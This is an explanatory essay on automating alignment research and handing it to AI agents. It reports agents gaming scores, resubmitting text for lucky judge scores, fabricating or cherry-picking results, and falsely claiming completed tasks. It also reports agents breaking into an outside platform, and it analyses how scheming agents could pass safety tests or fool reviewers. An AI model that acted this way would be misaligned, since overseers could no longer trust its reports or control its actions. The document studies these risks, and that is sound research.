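*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. In each, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work, which the system scored and ranked. Reading all of this work was hard, so the researchers also copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then judged how closely the agent's aims matched the researchers' intentions.

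The first project was to teach a model sets of invented concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the transcripts showed that some agents had spent part of their time gaming the score, which the researcher had missed. One agent explained that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The overall result was still reasonably good.

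In the second, agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their first attempts achieved the highest possible score by accident, so the agents designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went similarly. This suggests that agents can sometimes make good judgements about what to measure. The researchers still had to verify the result, and the agents' descriptions of their work had become increasingly hard to understand.

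The third project had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and write a blog post about it, which AI judges would score. The agents noticed that the same text could score 3.0 one time and 5.75 another, and began resubmitting it, hoping for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. When the researchers asked them to try something new, they made small edits and then went back to resubmitting. The team notes that the agents may have taken the task less seriously because it fixed the conclusion in advance.

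The researchers made the opposite mistake with a repeat of this project, dismissing all of it although some agents had done stretches of real research. The team thinks that people who already have an impression of how a run went tend to ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. They then miss cheating when they expect success and useful work when they expect failure.

Repeated runs generally arrived at the same strategies and failed in the same ways. This makes the agents more predictable, but ten runs that agree may be little more convincing than one.

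### Results that didn't match the experiments

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports on a talk by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, whose team tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. When experiments didn't go as expected, the systems fabricated results. They also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said that finding this took "a lot of sleuthing" and that researchers who use AI in their studies might not notice it. A reader who sees only the finished paper has even less information to judge from.

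Reporting the best of several runs causes the same bias as taking the best of 150 methods. Chen and colleagues disclosed how many methods the agents had tried, so readers can allow for the bias, which they can't do if an agent hides its other runs.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), apparently the preprint behind the talk, also found that such systems chose inappropriate benchmarks, misused metrics and let test data leak into training. A co-developer of Agent Laboratory called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said that current systems come with warnings that people need to oversee every stage. Shah's team wants the systems to keep logs of everything they try, so that someone can compare the report with the work.

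Newer agents have similar problems, although outright fabrication may be less common than it looks. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents misreport results under pressure to finish, cites a benchmark in which 80% of agents' results were fabricated or invalid. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at another benchmark, in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed an AI judge's integrity check.

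The researchers checked 256 of the numbers in 18 of these papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Signs of overt cheating were very rare. This is more reassuring about the agents' honesty than about the accuracy of their papers, because a real number attached to the wrong experiment misleads readers just as much as an invented one.

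Misattribution is also harder to catch. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would accept between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also uses the surrounding text to work out which experiment a number should come from. When it certified a number, it was right in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only 23% of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so people would still have to check them.

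On a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed twice as many as the first did but ranked the developers' agents in the same order. The ranking may therefore be more reliable than the pass rate of 21 in 135.

### From having ideas to evaluating them

| Task | Who chose the measure | Who or what judged the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Researchers | A program with the correct answers | PGR of 0.97, but no measurable gain at production scale |
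| Ten alignment failures | Researchers | Programs and AI judges | 26–96% of the gap closed |
| Hidden behaviour that survives training | Researchers at first, then the agents | Researchers | A useful result |
| Blog post | Researchers | AI judges | The same text over and over |
| Two open research questions | Nobody | The original authors | Two rejections |
| Whole projects by Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 | Largely the agents | Researchers who examined the work | Fabricated and selective results |

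The agents did best when people had chosen the measure carefully and a computer could apply it with little compute. People therefore supplied much of the judgement in these experiments before the agents started. For example, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, meaning measures that agents can improve on without exploiting their flaws. The earlier model of picking the best of many ideas supports this. Let R be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, and let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning idea is then worth

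√R × m

With 150 ideas and an R of 0.5, this is 1.87. Ten times as many ideas would raise it to 2.37, as would raising R to 0.8 with the same 150 ideas. When ideas are scarce, producing more of them is worthwhile. Once agents can produce hundreds in two days, a better measure is worth more than another thousand ideas, and this calculation doesn't even include the agents' search for flaws in the measure.

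Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to a human researcher. Spending half an hour reading each of the 1,601 short papers would take about 800 hours and cost about $120,000 at the researcher's rate. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a handful of runs.

The two rejected papers show that evaluation isn't the only bottleneck. The agents received accurate criticism but couldn't act on it, so on open-ended questions they also lacked good enough ideas. More capable models may overcome this, but people will then have many more plausible papers to judge, most of them without a score.

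Some alignment problems may never have a good benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that there is none for failures that are new or very rare, so agents have nothing to measure their progress against. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, which makes each test slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about convincing work with undetected errors, which could leave people wrongly confident that a system is safe.

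### Alien science

Evaluation would become harder still if people could no longer understand the ideas. Wen and colleagues use the term "alien science" for the possibility that agents will make discoveries people wouldn't have thought of. One of their agents' methods already seemed alien to them. It keeps only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit how the strong model groups similar texts, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. People can still understand this method, and the researchers spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves.

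The researchers expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Agents would then have no reason to prefer methods that people can understand, and science would become "merely hill-climbing", which means raising a score step by step. They suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

So far, agents have mostly refined familiar methods, as they did on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues pushed them further by accepting only methods an AI judge considered novel. In the Petri audit, the resulting method did much better on power seeking than the one from the ordinary search, but worse on sycophancy.

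The agents' reports may become incomprehensible before their ideas do. One submission at Arcadia Impact had a title that began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The short papers that Chen and colleagues required partly solve this problem, because the agent has to explain its method in full before it knows the result.

People could still use a method they didn't understand if it kept passing tests on new data, but they would have trouble predicting where it would fail. When the second weak-to-strong method failed on code, the researchers could explain why because they knew it relied on the strong model's own guesses. If they hadn't understood the method, they would have known only that the score had dropped.

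## When could AI agents be trusted to take over alignment research?

In the experiments with research agents, people usually decided what counted as success and what the results meant. Some AI safety researchers want agents to make these judgements too, including whether the next generation of AI agents is safe.

### The handover plan

The plan starts with an AI system, Agent 0, that people can still check themselves. As Bowkis and colleagues describe it, the work then proceeds in a cycle:

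1. People establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align a slightly more capable system, Agent 1.
3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, a final estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming.
4. If the estimate is low and the developer trusts it, Agent 1 goes into use and helps to align and assess Agent 2, and so on.

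An overall safety assessment might be, for example, a safety case, a risk report or one expert's opinion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whatever the form, the estimate has to be calibrated, which means that about one in a hundred of the systems with an estimated 1% chance of scheming are in fact scheming.

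If Agent 1 is going to do alignment research, assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2. Even if Agent 1 has no hidden objective, the chain could break because nobody can tell its good research from its bad.

Early on, agents try to improve alignment scores, build test scenarios and monitor other models. People set the targets, decide how much they can infer about the real system from each result, and write the assessment. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and they assemble more and more of the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at this stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. Judgement shifts to the agents gradually, so there may be no single point when anyone decides to delegate it.

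### Why researchers want to hand over the work

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as humans. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that the argument for using AI was essentially the same as for recruiting another person to a field still working out the basics. The difference is that a developer can get more AI researchers by buying more processors.

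AI already helps to make AI more capable. If this work became ten times as fast while alignment research stayed at human speed, alignment researchers would have about five weeks to deal with what used to be a year's progress. Carlsmith (2025) uses this scenario in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* to argue that human researchers, who are slow and scarce, would probably run out of time unless the problem turned out to be easy or developers held back.

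He also argues that, instead of solving the whole problem themselves, people could aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the lesser system, and it may well be much easier.

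Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and still favours this route. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that developers only need a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He is encouraged by automated audits like those Anthropic ran with Petri. Successive Claude models did much better in these audits during 2025, and fairly simple changes to the training data and prompts brought one kind of misbehaviour close to zero. By the end of the year, Claude was writing almost all the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts.

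Leike doesn't claim that this settles the matter. People can still read and understand what current models produce, and many of today's methods depend on that. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He points out that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of the team's time. That is a good reason to expect a large speed-up, but the time these decisions take is a poor guide to how much they matter, since a badly chosen measure can spoil months of otherwise competent work.

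Aiming for AI researchers that are as good as people also has a drawback. If experts systematically misjudge some kind of evidence, an AI researcher that matches them will make the same mistake in far more papers.

### Judging the research and judging the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and either could help people come to trust such a researcher. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow the equations, or can look into its authors' reputation and the peer review. In the flattery project, the team could count the flattering answers again, or find out how reliable the agent had been on earlier projects with known answers.

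Most evaluation combines the two, as in Carlsmith's example of a detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi. Suppose honest suspects give an alibi like this 90% of the time and ordinary liars 10% of the time. The alibi then favours innocence by nine to one. But if the suspect is a skilled liar who could also give one 90% of the time, the alibi is no evidence of innocence. A persuasive safety paper likewise becomes weaker evidence as its author gets better at writing persuasive papers, unless people have some other reason to trust the author.

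People usually have such a reason with human colleagues, because they know that their colleagues are mostly trying to do good research. Researchers' ability to evaluate one another's work therefore doesn't show that they can evaluate an agent's. To get similar evidence about an agent, researchers could study how its behaviour on tasks they can mark carries over to harder ones, or inspect its reasoning and internal activity. Both methods have the weaknesses described earlier, and a scheming agent could try to mislead people who use them.

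Carlsmith also thinks alignment research is easiest to evaluate when progress means raising a score. Experimental work is harder to evaluate, but it resembles biology or physics, where scientists have a good record of working out which results to believe. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, where people can only think and argue, and often still disagree.

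He therefore suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

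This order makes sense, given that agents have done best on problems where their work can be scored. But Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Developers would need at least one such case before relying on their first AI alignment researcher. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do whatever new conceptual work this requires without AI help.

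Scheming would make all of this harder. Reviewers who catch honest mistakes may miss deliberately hidden ones, and a scheming agent could withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful experimental work from such agents if they could verify it thoroughly, but he finds the prospect frightening and would want it to be temporary. In April 2025, he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. Developers would need new evidence to say the same of later models, some of which have tried to avoid detection.

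### When would agents be safer than human overseers?

People can lose control of research before they formally give it up. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose 2025 plan helped inspire Bowkis and colleagues' version, imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. That is as much work as 5,000 people would do in an eight-hour day. Reviewing each task for just one minute would take 21 full-time reviewers. Someone might still have to approve the work, but she wouldn't know if the agents were faking their safety results.

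Clymer asks whether agents would do the work more safely than people, not whether they would be perfectly safe. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. On this view, a developer should hand over a task if the agents meet two conditions:

- Capability: they are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires, including foreseeing the consequences of their actions and noticing where they might be wrong.
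- Trust: they are about as safe as they appear in tests, and will stay at least as safe as people until the task is finished.

Capability is easier to test. Researchers could work with the agents for several months and see who turns out to be right when they disagree. They could also leave a particular year's safety research out of a model's training data and see how much of that research the model rediscovers.

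A scheming agent could pass all of these tests, so a separate argument is needed for trusting agents. Clymer's main argument is inductive. If agents behave safely at the start and aren't faking it, they will try to stay safe, for example by testing one another and correcting small changes for the worse. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a slight push. He doesn't know whether real agents would behave like this, but argues that they only need to correct themselves as well as people would.

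Clymer suggests further protections in case the agents turn out to be misaligned. One is to arrange them so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to avoid setting off an alarm. Suppose four agents would have to take part, and each has a 10% chance of being willing. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four are willing is 1 in 10,000. If they are copies that always make the same choice, it is 1 in 10.

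The argument for trust also depends on the agents being different enough from one another. Clymer notes that a bad idea that a human overseer might have noticed could spread among identical agents. He therefore requires that agents' failures be no more correlated with each other than with a person's. Copies of a single model probably wouldn't meet this requirement.

Comparing agents with people also doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because agents could be safer than a few overworked reviewers and still be too dangerous to use.

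A developer doesn't have to hand over everything at once. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes deferring fully on some tasks while keeping control of others. It also argues that developers who plan to defer to AI systems should do so when the systems are only slightly more capable than the work requires. This limits what could go wrong, but leaves little margin if the developer has overestimated the system's judgement.

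### Errors without bad intentions

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever schemes. They are concerned that research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, leading the developer to release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe. They set aside sabotage, and also the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because people would notice that.

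Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is aligned, because that would require putting the system in a position to do serious harm and waiting to see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of internal activity. Someone then has to judge what each result implies about the real system and how strong the evidence is overall. Bowkis and colleagues consider both tasks hard to supervise, so agents that learn from human judgement will also learn its mistakes.

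Keeping these judgements for people and giving agents only clearly defined tasks would help less than it seems. An agent that looks for misbehaviour in a new model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario, how to interpret the model's response and what to report. Any of these choices can affect the final assessment.

Current models already make many errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. People also make mistakes in research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes of AI agents may be harder to find:

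1. Training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for these. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
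4. Agents produce more research, which leaves less time to review each paper and creates more possible connections between papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs, whereas a thousand form 499,500.
5. Aligning very capable systems may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

The evidence for these reasons varies. Training on approval increased the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, and repeated runs of research agents have tended to arrive at the same strategies. The claim about mistakes no person would make rests mostly on examples, and the one about incomprehensible arguments is a prediction. But the argument doesn't depend on all five reasons, because the plan could fail even if agents made only as many undetected errors as people do.

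In most sciences, researchers eventually discover their errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that carried light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. This process works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is harder to test a hypothesis conclusively. Relying on it in alignment research could also be dangerous, because researchers may not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until the system it wrongly cleared does serious harm.

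Errors could spread further once agents devise their own measures of success, because a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that tries to improve results on it.

### Ten papers that agree

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such papers might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

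Before reading the papers, the developer considers scheming and safety equally likely. Each paper favours safety by 2 to 1, which means that its result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds of safety:

odds of safety = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

chance of scheming = 1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers show nothing, because a scheming agent would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. To keep the calculation simple, let a safe agent always produce a favourable result. A scheming agent does so half of the time if the assumption is true, and always if it is false. The chance of getting ten favourable results is then

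- from a safe agent: 1
- from a scheming agent: 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

Safety and scheming were equally likely at the start, so

chance of scheming = 0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

A developer who treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, and more papers of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
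|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

One more paper that also favoured safety by 2 to 1 but didn't rely on the assumption would lower the chance from 17% to 9%. Testing the assumption could help even more. If the developer could reduce the chance that it was false from 20% to 2%, the ten original papers would leave only a 2% chance of scheming.

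The risk also depends on what happens to the results when the assumption is false. If they became random, with half of them favourable whatever the agent was like, ten favourable results in a row would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the chance of scheming would be only about 0.12%. An assumption is dangerous if, when it is false, an agent looks safe whether or not it is. One example is the assumption that agents don't recognise an honesty test.

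Researchers know about some shared assumptions, such as two papers' reliance on the same method for reading a model's internal activity. Others are hard to find, and comparing papers two at a time can miss them. Suppose papers A and B each have an even chance of being wrong, independently of each other, and paper C is wrong only when exactly one of them is. Errors in any two of the papers then look unrelated, but knowing whether each of those two is wrong is enough to work out whether the third is.

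The connections can also change. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed agents couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time.

### Why oversight methods struggle to combine the evidence

Debate and similar methods break a question into parts that are easier to judge. When Alice and Bob disagreed about the number of flattering answers, the counts for each half had to add up to the total, so one wrong count was enough to refute Alice. The parts of a safety assessment don't add up this way. A judge could correctly confirm that each of the ten papers favours safety by 2 to 1 and still not know whether the chance of scheming is 0.1% or 17%. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols aren't suitable for evaluating overall safety assessments.

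This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a critic could point out that the ten papers share an assumption. But the critic would have to notice the assumption first, and the judge would then have to estimate how likely it is to be false. Her estimate would almost entirely determine the calculated chance of scheming, which would be about 5% if she put the chance of a false assumption at 5%, and about 29% if she put it at 40%. Competent experts could easily disagree by that much about a theory of how AI agents behave.

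Safety engineers can address part of this problem with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which others, with a probability for each dependence. It would give the right answer for the ten papers if someone included the shared assumption and estimated its probability well, but nobody can include an assumption that nobody has thought of.

### How well do the replies hold up?

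Human research has many of the same faults. Researchers share assumptions, follow fashions and write for reviewers, and alignment is a young field with few experts. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human safety assessments could fail for the same reasons, so their argument doesn't justify relying on people alone. But agents could make these problems worse. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, even though no individual has especially good judgement. A field in which one model or a few similar ones did most of the research would lose much of that protection.

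Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would expose results that arose by chance, but not mistakes that all copies of a model make.

Developers could also give less weight to research by agents. If they treated each of the ten papers as favouring safety by only 1.1 to 1, the odds of safety would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1, and the estimated chance of scheming would be 28%. This would avoid overconfidence, but developers would learn little from the papers, however good they were. Discounting every paper gives up much of what agents could contribute, so it makes sense to find out which ones deserve more weight.

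A more promising reply is to delegate measurable problems first. Leike argues that alignment researchers have already made many problems measurable. For example, they can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and the alignment of released models by automated audits. Anthropic's researchers made a similar argument for their ten alignment failures.

It makes sense to let agents develop fixes before they assess safety, because if a fix for flattery works on benchmarks but fails after release, people can probably detect that and try again. This order doesn't solve the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because someone still has to judge whether good scores mean that a new system is safe.

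Some researchers also dispute the claim that developers can't learn safely from failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that AI has progressed more incrementally than some people feared, which lets developers adjust their safeguards with each new model. It notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of current AI development, and others still fear there won't be enough time for this. So far, this approach has at least exposed visible misconduct. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But people learned from that failure because they discovered it, and by then the agents had already attacked an outside company. A system that behaved well until it could do irreversible harm would give no such warning.

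Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. Carlsmith discusses several alternatives to automating alignment research, including a long global pause and using AI to develop emulations of human brains that could do the work quickly. He considers it unwise to count on any of them. Redwood Research expects that refusing to defer to AI systems will become increasingly uncompetitive as they improve.

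The dangers of waiting can justify accepting some risk, but they also make it more important to estimate that risk correctly. Suppose waiting a year carried a 5% chance that a less careful competitor would release a scheming system first, and that this would be as bad as the developer's own system scheming. A developer who put its own system's chance of scheming at 0.1% would go ahead, but it would wait if it knew the chance was really 17%. Carlsmith also thinks that extra time would remain very valuable after agents had taken over much of the research.

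Finally, agents could condense the research so that people have less to read. If an agent chose the ten most important papers out of a thousand, it would be easier to look for shared assumptions, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent write a few new papers that capture the findings of the whole body of research. A separate agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and more accurate predictions would earn a higher score.

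Condensing a thousand papers into a handful is worth trying, since people could study the handful properly. But the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones. If all thousand papers relied on the same false assumption, a perfect summary would reproduce their false conclusion. Condensing them would help only if it made the assumption easier to see, which the score doesn't directly reward. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team use agents to hide errors in a body of research while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. This could show how often condensing the research makes errors easier to catch.

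### What AI companies said they would require

In 2026, OpenAI began to ask for more evidence before continuing to train its most capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that no such frontier run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

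By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that OpenAI couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trained its most capable models without access to the live internet and monitored them. A developer that takes these precautions doesn't have to trust the safety assessment as much, but the precautions would protect it less well if agents also took over the containment and monitoring.

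The last stage of the plan is for AI systems to improve themselves without people. OpenAI has said that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company later proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at agreed levels of capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

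Anthropic's risk reports are another kind of overall safety assessment. In May, METR reviewed a section of the February report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised weaknesses in the staff survey and said the overall argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but didn't do so. METR's criticisms suggest that such a review can find serious gaps even in reports written by people.

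In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
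- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect it.

Separate evidence for each claim is better than a single overall impression, but the claims aren't independent. If people can't detect such reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none, and passing the tests may also mean less. Anyone who combines the four findings into one estimate has to decide how much they depend on one another.
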